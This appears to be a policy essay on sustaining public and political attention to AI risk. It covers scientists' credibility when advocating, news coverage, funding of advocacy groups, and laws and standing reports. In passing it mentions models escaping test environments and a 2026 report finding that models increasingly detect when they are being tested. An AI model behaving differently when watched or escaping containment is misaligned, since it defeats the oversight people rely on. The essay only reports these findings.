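Professors and science reporters usually keep their jobs when a government loses an election. Scientists can give a warning authority that doesn't depend on who governs, and journalists decide whether it reaches people between crises. *Endorsements vs. information* compared endorsements of a Covid-19 vaccine by a politician and a scientist in October 2020, when about two thirds of Americans in a control group intended to get vaccinated. An endorsement by Donald Trump, then president, lowered that share by 9 percentage points and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a senior government doctor, raised it by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. Still, by the following spring the intentions of unvaccinated people depended heavily on party, so having one trusted doctor had not been enough to keep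 vaccination out of politics.

Americans trust AI scientists less than scientists in general, but their views of AI scientists are also less partisan. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) report in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that Americans rated AI scientists 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. On a broader scale of 13 items, liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points over AI scientists, 0.85 over scientists in general and 1.32 over climate scientists. AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences. People who rated them poorly on this may have been thinking of those who build AI, so they might rate researchers who warn about it as more trustworthy.

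### When to publish, and how many should speak

Sagan was easier to attack because he announced the nuclear winter findings before the papers appeared. Two chemists in Utah did themselves far more harm in March 1989 by announcing cold fusion at a press conference before other laboratories had the details. Most attempts to reproduce their result failed within weeks.

A journal can take many months to publish a paper, and that delay is hard to justify if the danger is urgent. A reasonable compromise is to release the full paper on the day of the publicity and give it to reporters a few days earlier under embargo, meaning they agree not to publish before a set time. This lets them ask other scientists about it. If peer review isn't finished, the scientist should say so before someone else points it out.

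A single speaker usually attracts more attention than a list of names. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts their letter among several earlier warnings that drew a weaker political response than Coxon's resignation that September. But opponents can discredit one person, as they tried with Sagan. Public support from colleagues helped Coxon, including from Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher who called his account "broadly accurate". An advocate can arrange such support in advance by finding several scientists at different institutions who have read the evidence and are free to take calls on the day the speaker goes public.

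### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The best-known warning with many signatories is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence that the San Francisco non-profit released on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hundreds of others signed, from more than two dozen countries including China and Russia.

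The statement was meant to make it easier for experts to voice this fear by showing them how many others shared it. It helped that the statement was only one sentence long and made no request that signatories might have doubts about. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The psychologist Gary Marcus signed that letter but later told a Senate hearing that he took it "spiritually not literally", according to CIO Dive. Because the one-sentence statement requested nothing, it also committed nobody to anything. OpenAI's chief executive signed the statement, and in August 2024 his company opposed a Californian bill that would have required safety plans and audits for the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill.

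Most major news organisations covered the statement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Eight days after its release he announced the first international summit on AI safety, though he had already been discussing the subject with AI companies. The Center for AI Safety also pointed to a change of tone at the White House, where the press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier. It cited a federal research plan that mentioned existential risk, but the White House had published that plan a week before the statement.

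The statement's effect on the public is harder to detect. A poll taken shortly before its release found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement's exact wording, but the polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether concern rose. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful effort of its kind to win attention, but see little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulation. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile account, describes alarm about AI peaking and then falling that year.

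The statement has lasted better as a reference. Writers and pollsters were still citing it three years later, and an advocate can show it to an official who has heard that no serious scientist worries about extinction. It is less useful for showing the official what those scientists want done.

### What advocacy costs a scientist

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear losing credibility. Researchers have tested whether this fear is justified, mainly by using invented climate scientists. *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (Eos) describes an experiment in which a fictional meteorologist posted statements that ranged from plain facts to specific policies. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) compared a neutral article about garden paving with one that urged people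 to remove it. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) looked at rallies and then at civil disobedience. *Out of the labs and into the streets* compared scientists who joined a protest with scientists who only endorsed it.

Two other studies concern party politics. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) varied the political posts on academics' social media profiles. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told half of his participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020.

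| Study | What the scientist or journal did | Participants | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eos | Recommended climate policies | More than 1,200 | Almost none, apart from a slight loss for backing nuclear power |
| van Sebille and colleagues | Urged people to remove garden paving | 996 in the Netherlands | A gain of at most about 0.2 points out of 7 |
| Thürmer and colleagues, first experiment | Went to rallies and wrote to politicians | 491 in the US | Perceived competence fell by 0.15 standard deviations |
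| Thürmer and colleagues, second experiment | Blocked a railway and was arrested | 636 in the US | Perceived expertise fell by 0.63 standard deviations, and credibility of findings by 0.54 |
| *Out of the labs and into the streets* | Joined a protest instead of only endorsing it | 2,856 in the US | No sign of a loss |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Posted strongly partisan views | 1,700 in the US | 11 percent lower for Democrats, 39 percent lower for Republicans |
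| Zhang | Endorsed Biden | 3,885 in the US | Trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell by 0.85 standard deviations among Trump supporters and rose by 0.11 among Biden supporters |

Scientists seem to lose little or no credibility by recommending a policy unless the policy is controversial. *Controversy matters*, a study of 2,453 Americans that covered topics from flu to marijuana, also found that advocacy raised credibility in some conditions and lowered it in one. People's beliefs about the scientist's motives explained part of the difference. A scientist can therefore probably ask for reports of AI incidents without losing credibility. Asking for a worldwide halt to AI development is riskier, though none of these studies tested that request.

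The two findings about protest are less contradictory than they look. *Out of the labs and into the streets* had no comparison scientist who stayed out of the dispute, so it would not have detected any credibility a scientist lost just by endorsing the protest. Thürmer and colleagues compared the arrested scientist with one who taught classes and patiently answered questions, and every participant read about both, which probably exaggerated the contrast. Even so, a loss of half a standard deviation is large enough to take seriously. Trust in other scientists in the same field also fell, by 0.25 standard deviations.

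Taking sides in party politics can lose scientists trust and gain them little influence. Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden asked for the journal's articles on vaccines 23 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for those who hadn't read about it. They also trusted American scientists in general slightly less. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate. An advocate should read a scientist's social media posts before choosing them as a spokesperson. Alabrese and colleagues found that 44 percent of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a political position on a subject such as abortion or immigration.

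Scientists who keep their credibility when they advocate don't necessarily persuade people. The Dutch readers felt no more inclined to change their gardens, and scientists who joined or endorsed protests did not increase support for the policy they wanted. Scientists may persuade officials better than they persuade the public, but none of these experiments included officials.

Institutions have more to lose from campaigning than individuals do, because both parties may need their advice. Pielke argues in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that a petition by scientists about Reagan's missile defence plan ruined the chance of an independent expert assessment. This is somewhat overstated, since the American Physical Society published a detailed and sceptical study of the plan's laser and particle beam weapons in 1987. Still, a national academy that expects to judge AI risks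 for several administrations should leave campaigning to its members. The members can say which parts of their argument are findings and which are opinions, as the scientist in the Dutch article did.

### Scientists whose employers need government money

Scientists who aren't worried about the public's reaction may still stay silent because they fear their employer's. According to a survey cited by van Sebille and colleagues, 29 percent of scientists engage in advocacy and 58 percent are willing to, but some who hold back fear reprimands from their institutes or peers. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, also describes scientists' worry that colleagues will doubt their objectivity.

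In 1983 Sagan could speak more freely than his co-authors at NASA because he worked at Cornell. A private university gives less protection now. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze a reported $1 billion of Cornell's federal funding during a civil rights investigation unrelated to climate or nuclear research, and the university later paid to settle the dispute. An advocate should find out who funds a scientist's laboratory and ask her what risks she can take.

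Someone with a secure post and other funding can speak publicly, while a more exposed colleague checks the facts and stays out of the interviews. A scientist who speaks should learn the rules on press contact beforehand, use her own time and equipment, and say that she isn't speaking for her employer. She should keep dated copies of her public drafts, but not of anything confidential. It also helps to have a lawyer's number and a scientific society that has agreed to respond quickly. Condon had most of these defences and still left government, so nobody should promise a scientist that they will be enough.

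### What keeps reporters on the subject

Without a crisis, AI coverage tends to follow companies' announcements. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a study of British news in 2018, in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. ChatGPT has since made AI a much bigger news topic, but product launches still reliably make news. An advocate can offer reporters an independent scientist who will comment on a new model the day it is released.

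Specialist reporters notice developments that no company has announced. In January 2013 the *New York Times* closed its environment desk and promised that the coverage would not suffer. Its public editor, who reviewed the paper's work on behalf of readers, later found about a third fewer articles prominently featuring climate change than in the same months of 2012. A severe drought in the summer of 2012 may have raised that year's count, so closing the desk may not explain the whole decline. Specialists also keep sources, remember what officials promised and can tell an editor why a technical report matters. They need access to scientists who will explain the subject, and why their own views might be wrong, even when they have nothing to promote.

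Regular data and recurring expert reports give journalists a reason to write about a risk. Monthly temperature figures do this for climate change, and updated counts of nuclear warheads do it for disarmament. An AI organisation with little money could publish a quarterly count of serious incidents, using the same definition each time. It should publish the count even when there were few or no incidents, or reporters will rightly suspect that it only announces bad news.

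Foundations pay for some specialist reporters because many newsrooms can't afford them. In 2022 the Associated Press accepted $8 million from five foundations to hire about 20 climate journalists over three years, and said it would keep editorial control. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains and pays reporters who cover AI, and publishes Transformer. Some of its money comes from foundations that also fund AI safety work.

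Grants for reporting on extinction risk create a conflict of interest even if the funder never reads a draft. A foundation that pays for a reporter on the subject has influenced what gets covered, and the reporter may hesitate to investigate organisations that share her funder. Newsrooms that take money from AI companies have a similar conflict. OpenAI has given money to local news and pays large publishers to use their articles. A grant should fund coverage of a subject without requiring a particular conclusion, last several years, and give the funder no right to see articles in advance. The newsroom should disclose the grant beside each article and have other funders in case one stops paying. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation promised the investigative newsroom ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemic preparedness and biological threats, and had paid only about a third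 when his company collapsed.

### Requests for an opposing voice

False balance means giving a well-supported finding and a fringe objection equal weight. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined climate articles in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human-caused warming and to the claim that natural changes could explain all the warming. Supporters of an unpopular view can also demand balance, as the Marshall Institute did. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need to include a climate change denier to be impartial.

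Advocates who warn about AI can't simply copy the BBC's rule, because experts disagree about extinction. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A reporter who quotes only people who put the probability at 90 percent misleads readers about expert opinion, and so does one who presents the risk as science fiction.

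When a reporter asks for an opposing voice, the advocate should first ask which claim the reporter wants challenged. If the claim is that a model escaped its test environment, she can send the incident report and suggest asking the company for a reply. If it is about the probability of extinction, she should name two well-informed critics, preferably people who accept some of the evidence. If it is about a proposed law, opponents are easy to find, and she should ask only that the article mention who pays her and her opponents. Refusing to share a programme with a critic is usually a mistake, because the critic may then appear alone.

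### Books and films for a general audience

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is the most prominent recent book by AI-risk advocates. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity is on course to build a superintelligent AI that would kill everyone, and that the only safe choice is not to build it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has warned about AI for two decades. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and its website lists coverage by outlets as different as NPR and Steve Bannon's *War Room*. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* both named it one of the best books of 2025.

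The book's argument clearly reached many news organisations, but it has had less visible influence on what people do. By mid-2026, reportedly only a little over 1,000 people had committed to joining a march on Washington named after the book. Specialists were divided. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, says that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeats a story that the circle behind it told mostly between 2005 and 2008, and that many researchers have since joined the field without accepting all of that story. A reporter who needs an informed critic could start with that reviewer.

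The most detailed study of how the book's argument affects listeners comes from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 who answered both. Half worked outside universities, only four were undergraduates, and 82 percent had already heard at least a moderate amount about the subject.

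Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, but this was a move of only one range among the seven people could choose from. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Those who had heard only a little beforehand moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

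The results suggest that a talk can influence interested newcomers, at least for an evening. They can't show how it would affect people who would never attend a talk with that title. In a 2024 survey, only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 93 percent of this audience before the talk. The study also had no comparison group or follow-up survey, and 40 people answered only the first questionnaire, perhaps because some left unconvinced. Soares and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits, but somebody else should repeat the study because they were evaluating their own event.

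Films could reach people who don't attend talks. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers and promise of AI, came out in early 2026. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the news about Claude Mythos Preview that April. Pew found that concern about AI rose only two points in the year to June 2026, when both the book and the film came out. Pew's question didn't mention extinction, so it could have missed a change in that fear, but neither work seems to have changed public opinion much.

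The makers of the next film could measure its effect for a modest sum. *AI X-risk in the News* describes surveys in which people answered questions before and after seeing a single article or video, and rated their worry about AI from 0 to 10. The filmmakers could do the same with a random sample, show half of them something unrelated instead of the film, and survey everyone again a month later.

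## Funding, organisations and laws that last through years of low interest

A successful book or film holds public attention for a few months. Between these periods, somebody still has to pay specialists, keep draft laws up to date and keep track of what officials promised. Some movements have done this for decades with very little support, though they made sacrifices to do so.

### The women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s

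In *Social Movement Continuity*, the sociologist Verta Taylor (1989) traced the American women's movement of the 1960s back to the campaign that had won women the vote in 1920. Most studies had treated the 1960s movement as new, but Taylor linked it to the earlier campaign through a small organisation called the National Woman's Party. She called the party's quiet years a period of abeyance. *Abeyance structure* (Johsua, 2009) explains that Taylor took the word from a theory about how societies contain dissidents and used it to describe how dissidents keep their protest alive.

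The party had 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, about 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952, when only 200 were active. The press denounced feminism, and a popular book of 1947 described feminists as severe neurotics. According to *The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance* (Kaftan, 2020), Taylor thought an organisation in this position could save for later a network of activists, a stock of goals and tactics, and a shared identity that gives members a sense of purpose. Taylor found five features that helped the party do this. The explanations in the table follow Johsua.

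| Feature | What it means | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Temporality | The same people stay for many years | Experience and contacts, which a high turnover would scatter |
| Purposive commitment | Members are attached to the goal even when success looks unlikely | The goal itself, because members don't leave for more promising causes |
| Exclusiveness | The group shrinks to a small, like-minded core | Enough active people to keep the organisation going |
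| Centralisation | A few leaders make the decisions | Coordination, technical skill and a minimum of activity in the worst years |
| Culture | Members share beliefs that make sense of their isolation | A reason to stay |

The party's members helped secure President Kennedy's commission on the status of women in 1961 and the ban on sex discrimination in employment in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Four of the ten people who signed the National Organization for Women's original statement of purpose belonged to the party, and that organization became the largest group in the new movement. In the 1970s, campaigners for an equal rights amendment to the Constitution met at the party's house in Washington.

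Taylor's case can't show how often abeyance works, because the movement revived and fewer historians study groups that kept going for twenty years and then closed. Kaftan also cites Paul Bagguley, who objected that Taylor concentrated on formal organisations and that loose networks may simply disappear. Movements that consist mainly of online groups may face this risk.

An organisation can keep its people without employing all of them. Johsua describes a French far-left party, the Ligue communiste révolutionnaire, that lost much of its membership in the 1980s. Those who remained kept the party's premises and printing press, but many put most of their effort into trade unions and associations for the homeless and unemployed. They stayed in practice and in touch until protest revived in 1995. Similarly, a specialist in AI risk could work in cybersecurity or biosecurity for a few lean years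 and then come back.

The features that held the National Woman's Party together also kept newcomers out. Members fought in 1947 and 1953 over whether to expand, and the leadership preferred a small vanguard. One member called the party an "elect body". Others complained that its leader, Alice Paul, treated herself and her circle as an elite. When interest in women's rights returned, some of the new movement's founders came from the party, but it did not become a mass organisation again.

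The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which drew on interviews with 68 people, found a similar problem in nuclear policy. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. A group trying to survive years of low interest could take on one or two trainees every year, even when it can barely afford them, and give them work that outsiders will see.

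### The MacArthur Foundation leaves nuclear policy

The MacArthur Foundation, which commissioned this evaluation, was also the reason many interviewees were worried about money. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* puts its nuclear giving since the early 1980s at roughly $550 million, in nearly 2,000 grants. In 2015 it set a goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. At the end of 2020 it decided to leave the field. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board acknowledged its grantees had achieved a good deal, but judged that "there was no longer a line of sight" to the goal.

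Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or roughly a third. MacArthur put its share at about 45 percent. Toma expected a newer funder, Longview Philanthropy, to contribute around $10 million a year, so she forecast $42 million a year for the field after MacArthur's exit (47 − 15 + 10). The loss would be that modest only if Longview gave as much as it planned. The overall figure also doesn't show the effect on groups that had hardly any other large funder.

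MacArthur did more than most departing funders to ease its exit. It spread about $30 million over three final years, including $12.8 million in flexible grants to ten organisations it regarded as the field's infrastructure. By late 2024 nearly half of the ten had found some replacement money, though most still doubted that they could carry on as before. The recipients included the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had survived the hostility of the 1940s and still needed donors.

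Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while MacArthur was winding down its nuclear funding, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The timing was partly bad luck, but a funder that judges its work by a fixed target is likely to leave when politics turns hostile, because the target then looks furthest away. For a danger that lasts decades, the funder would do better to ask whether the field could respond if an opportunity came next year.

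A funder may have good reasons to leave a field. Some people in philanthropy thought that MacArthur had spent a great deal for too little effect. Toma disagreed with MacArthur's exit, but described how a sole funder can keep a weak organisation running for years with too little money to do anything well. She had closed an organisation herself and thought that some nuclear groups should merge or wind down. Keeping a group going is useful only if it retains people or knowledge that others would miss.

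### How long a group survives

A simple budget shows how exposed an organisation is to losing one funder. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a group spends $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month, and its income just covers this. One foundation provides half. If the foundation leaves and nobody replaces it, the group is short by $50,000 a month, and reserves of $600,000 last 12 months. In general:

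months of survival = reserves ÷ monthly shortfall

| Reserves | Largest funder gives 25% of income | Largest funder gives 50% | Largest funder gives 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (3 months of spending) | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| $600,000 (6 months of spending) | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| $1.2 million (12 months of spending) | 48 months | 24 months | 16 months |

Halving the largest funder's share of income extends an organisation's survival after that funder leaves by as much as doubling its reserves. Early spending cuts also help more than their size suggests. If the group with $600,000 in reserves loses the funder that provided half its income and cuts spending by a fifth in the first month, its monthly shortfall drops from $50,000 to $30,000 and the reserves last 20 months instead of 12. Redundancy payments would use up some of the gain, and the group would lose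 the contacts of the staff it dismisses.

The table assumes that the other donors stay, which is optimistic when the subject is out of fashion. If they reduce their gifts by a fifth at the same time, the shortfall rises to $60,000 and the group has 10 months. To last a four-year presidential term without cuts after losing half its income, the group would need reserves equal to two years of spending. Few advocacy groups have that much, and some donors avoid groups that do. Only unrestricted money counts as a reserve, since a grant for a particular study can't pay the rent after the study ends. A year's notice from the departing funder adds 12 months to every figure in the table, so an advocate should ask for notice when she negotiates the grant.

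### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, ran out of money in 2025 after about two years. It wanted a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers, and openly cited catastrophic risk as the reason. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and ran eight briefings. Legislators' offices accepted its changes to draft bills in three cases.

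A former employee concedes that nobody really knows what difference the group made, and that it hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs. Two members of the founding team left early. But the former employee blames funders for demanding more of advocates than of researchers, and estimates that advocacy receives less than 3 percent of the money for AI safety. An advocate may spend two years getting to know aides before a bill comes up, with nothing like a researcher's finished paper to show donors in the meantime. American tax law makes advocacy even harder to fund, because donors can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't make such gifts at all.

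These explanations come from someone who lost a job when the group closed, though that person changed the account in response to other people's criticisms of the group. Funders may have been right about this organisation and still too reluctant to pay for advocacy in general. The group closed more than a year before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation made members of Congress want to hear about loss of control. Before leaving, the staff put together internal documents for any successor, which can preserve a draft law but not the trust an aide develops over five meetings with the same person.

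### New money from AI companies

The next problem may be that too much money arrives at once, when employees of AI companies can sell their shares. In *The Flood*, Leicht compares this to the flooding of the Nile, which fed Egypt only because farmers had dug channels beforehand.

He thinks there are too few channels for this money. Only a handful of AI safety groups have experienced political staff, a super PAC and access to Congress. These groups have also committed to one strategy, which is to defeat early compromises in the expectation of better terms later and to hold together a very broad alliance against federal limits on state laws. Employees who care about safety but would accept such a compromise have almost nobody to fund. They might keep their money, or give it to the existing groups anyway, until those groups have more than they can use well. Large and visible spending by a few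 groups could also mobilise opponents and make politicians suspicious of the whole subject.

Leicht liked the Trahan-Obernolte draft that these groups rejected, but his argument doesn't depend on that view. Groups that already have money build a record and connections, which bring in more money, so the field could stay narrow even if donors disagree with one another. One alternative disappeared when the Center for AI Policy closed. Donors who want other alternatives would have to fund them well before the next election, because a new group needs time to hire people officials trust.

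Fifty donors who all work for the same two or three companies may look like a diverse group, but their wealth depends on the same share prices. If those prices fall, many of the donors will stop giving in the same month, so a careful treasurer would count them as one funder. A good use for part of a windfall is to build reserves at several organisations, so that they still have money after public interest and share prices have both fallen.

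### What it takes to undo a commitment

Private money can pay for people to keep repeating a warning outside government, but how long the warning stays on the government's agenda depends largely on who has the power to remove it.

| Form | Example | Who can undo it | What lasted | What went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | US order on AI, 2023 | The president alone | The AI Safety Institute and some rules for federal agencies | Companies' duty to share safety data |
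| Agency without its own law | US AI Safety Institute | A cabinet secretary | Testing and voluntary agreements with companies | Its name, two directors and its published reports |
| Agency with its own law | US arms control agency, 1961 | Congress and the president | Most of its duties, inside the State Department | Its independence |
| Statute with continuing duties | UK Climate Change Act 2008 | Parliament | Targets, an independent committee and grounds for lawsuits | Agreement between the main parties |
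| Report required by law | US National Climate Assessment | Congress and the president, though officials can obstruct it | The legal duty and five published editions | The authors of the sixth |

President Trump revoked the 2023 order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). His party's platform had promised this the previous summer, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), so the order's supporters had about six months to preserve its contents by other means. A president can also issue a new order as quickly as he revokes an old one, and his successor can revoke the new one too. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before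 other partners get it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence.

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because its work suited the new government too. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept its main job of testing models and dealing with companies, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. A taskforce through which it tests models with defence, energy and health agencies grew, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

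The losses became more serious in 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment, after learning that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match the president's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

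Its officials had also begun to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That is possible, since a distant office has little effect if nobody reads its reports. But the public can't judge which is happening while the reports stay secret.

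In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would stop a cabinet secretary from closing the centre, but it would not ensure that the director's post is filled or that test results are published, as the empty White House pandemic office shows. A stronger bill would also give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results by a set date, with exceptions for dangerous details.

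A 1961 law set up the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and made its director the president's main adviser on arms control, but presidents found ways round it. After the first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union, in 1972, the Nixon administration replaced most of the agency's senior officials and cut its budget by about a third. In 1983 Reagan dismissed its director and appointed Kenneth Adelman, whom many senators thought too sceptical of arms control for the job. The agency became part of the State Department in 1999, under a law that Senator Jesse Helms had pressed for. The State Department still has to send Congress the yearly report that the agency used to produce on whether other countries keep their arms control agreements.

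### The Climate Change Act

The UK Climate Change Act is probably the best example of a law that keeps a long-term danger on the agenda. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, began campaigning for it in 2005 and won support in every large party. The House of Commons passed it in 2008 by 463 votes to 3. The act works through a repeated sequence:

1. The law sets a target for 2050, originally a cut in emissions of 80 percent from their 1990 level.
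2. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on a limit for each five-year period, and Parliament approves the limit about twelve years before the period begins.
3. The government has to publish plans for staying within the limits.
4. Every year the committee reports to Parliament on progress, and ministers have to reply.

Each step required by the UK's Climate Change Act gives reporters a story and campaigners a deadline, whoever is in power. In 2016 Theresa May abolished the Department of Energy and Climate Change, but its duties under the Act passed to another ministry. Three years later, her government strengthened the Act's emissions target to net zero on the advice of the Climate Change Committee. Campaigners challenged the government's climate plans in court and won in 2022 and 2024, and both times ministers had to write new plans.

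By 2024 British emissions were about half of their 1990 level. Not all of this is due to the Climate Change Act, because emissions were already falling when it passed in 2008 and the closure of coal power stations caused much of the later fall. A government can also weaken the policies that the targets depend on without changing the act, as Rishi Sunak did in 2023 when he postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035.

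The agreement between the parties lasted about 15 years. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party won the next election, due by August 2029. May called this a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, also wants to abandon the net zero target. Repeal would need only an ordinary majority in the Commons, and the House of Lords could delay it by about a year. An American law is harder to repeal because the House, the Senate and usually the president have to agree. However, American governments seem more willing than British ones to leave a law in place and ignore it.

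George W. Bush's administration missed the legal deadline for the second National Climate Assessment. Environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to produce it by the following May. In 2018 Trump's first administration published a volume of the fourth assessment on the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news. The timing itself drew news coverage, and Trump told reporters that he didn't believe the economic findings. In 2025 his second administration dismissed the assessment's authors. A legal duty to report gives outsiders grounds to sue, but a court can't write the report itself. It helps if the law assigns the report to a body outside the government, as Congress did with its study of nuclear war.

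### News on a schedule

Some regular warnings don't need a government's permission. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947, when it showed seven minutes to midnight. A board of experts now reviews the setting every January. In January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, and named nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI among the reasons. The announcement costs little and needs no new event, yet news organisations around the world cover it every year.

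The Doomsday Clock reliably attracts coverage, but there is little sign that it changes policy or brings people into campaigns. Meyer points out that in 2023, when most people were paying hardly any attention to nuclear weapons, it stood at 90 seconds to midnight, compared with 17 minutes in 1991. If the clock mobilised people, its most alarming settings should have coincided with large movements. One did in 1984, when the clock stood at three minutes, but the nuclear freeze campaign had already peaked.

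The Doomsday Clock's setting is a judgement rather than a measurement, so critics can dismiss it as a stunt. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* changed it only occasionally in those years. After decades of warnings, the clock has little room to move closer to midnight, and few readers can say what a move of four seconds means. An organisation copying the clock would do better to publish a count that can fall as well as rise, such as the number of warheads or serious AI incidents.

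The International AI Safety Report is closer to the assessments of the United Nations climate panel. Governments requested it at the first AI summit, in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed, with a panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. The 2026 edition reports that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Because AI changes too fast for a yearly report to keep up, two shorter updates also came out in autumn 2025.

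The report summarises evidence and recommends no policies. This gives officials who accept its findings no specific action to take, but makes it easier for governments that disagree to support it. Even so, the United States, which had taken part in the first edition, declined to back the second. The loss was mainly symbolic, since the experts published without US support. They depend more on Britain, whose AI Security Institute provides the report's staff.

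The AI report's influence is hard to trace. The first edition appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit, where neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Two editions may be too few to judge by. The climate panel's early reports also changed little by themselves, but governments had them at hand when they negotiated. An advocate can make more of the AI report by preparing one request, based on one of its findings, for the day it is published.

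### When a standing body reassures too much

An office or a yearly report may reassure the public too much, as Meyer thinks arms control did. In an extreme case, Turkish women gained the vote in national elections in 1934, and the Turkish Women's Union, which had campaigned for it, dissolved the next year. Kaftan reports two explanations. One is that the members voted to close because they had reached their goal. The other is that the country's leaders wanted the union gone and argued that women who already had all their rights had no reason to organise. Turkey then had no effective women's organisation until about 1960. Reassurance can't be the whole explanation, because one-party rule, economic trouble and the Second World War contributed. The National Woman's Party had avoided dissolving by taking up a new demand, the equal rights amendment, within three years of winning the vote.

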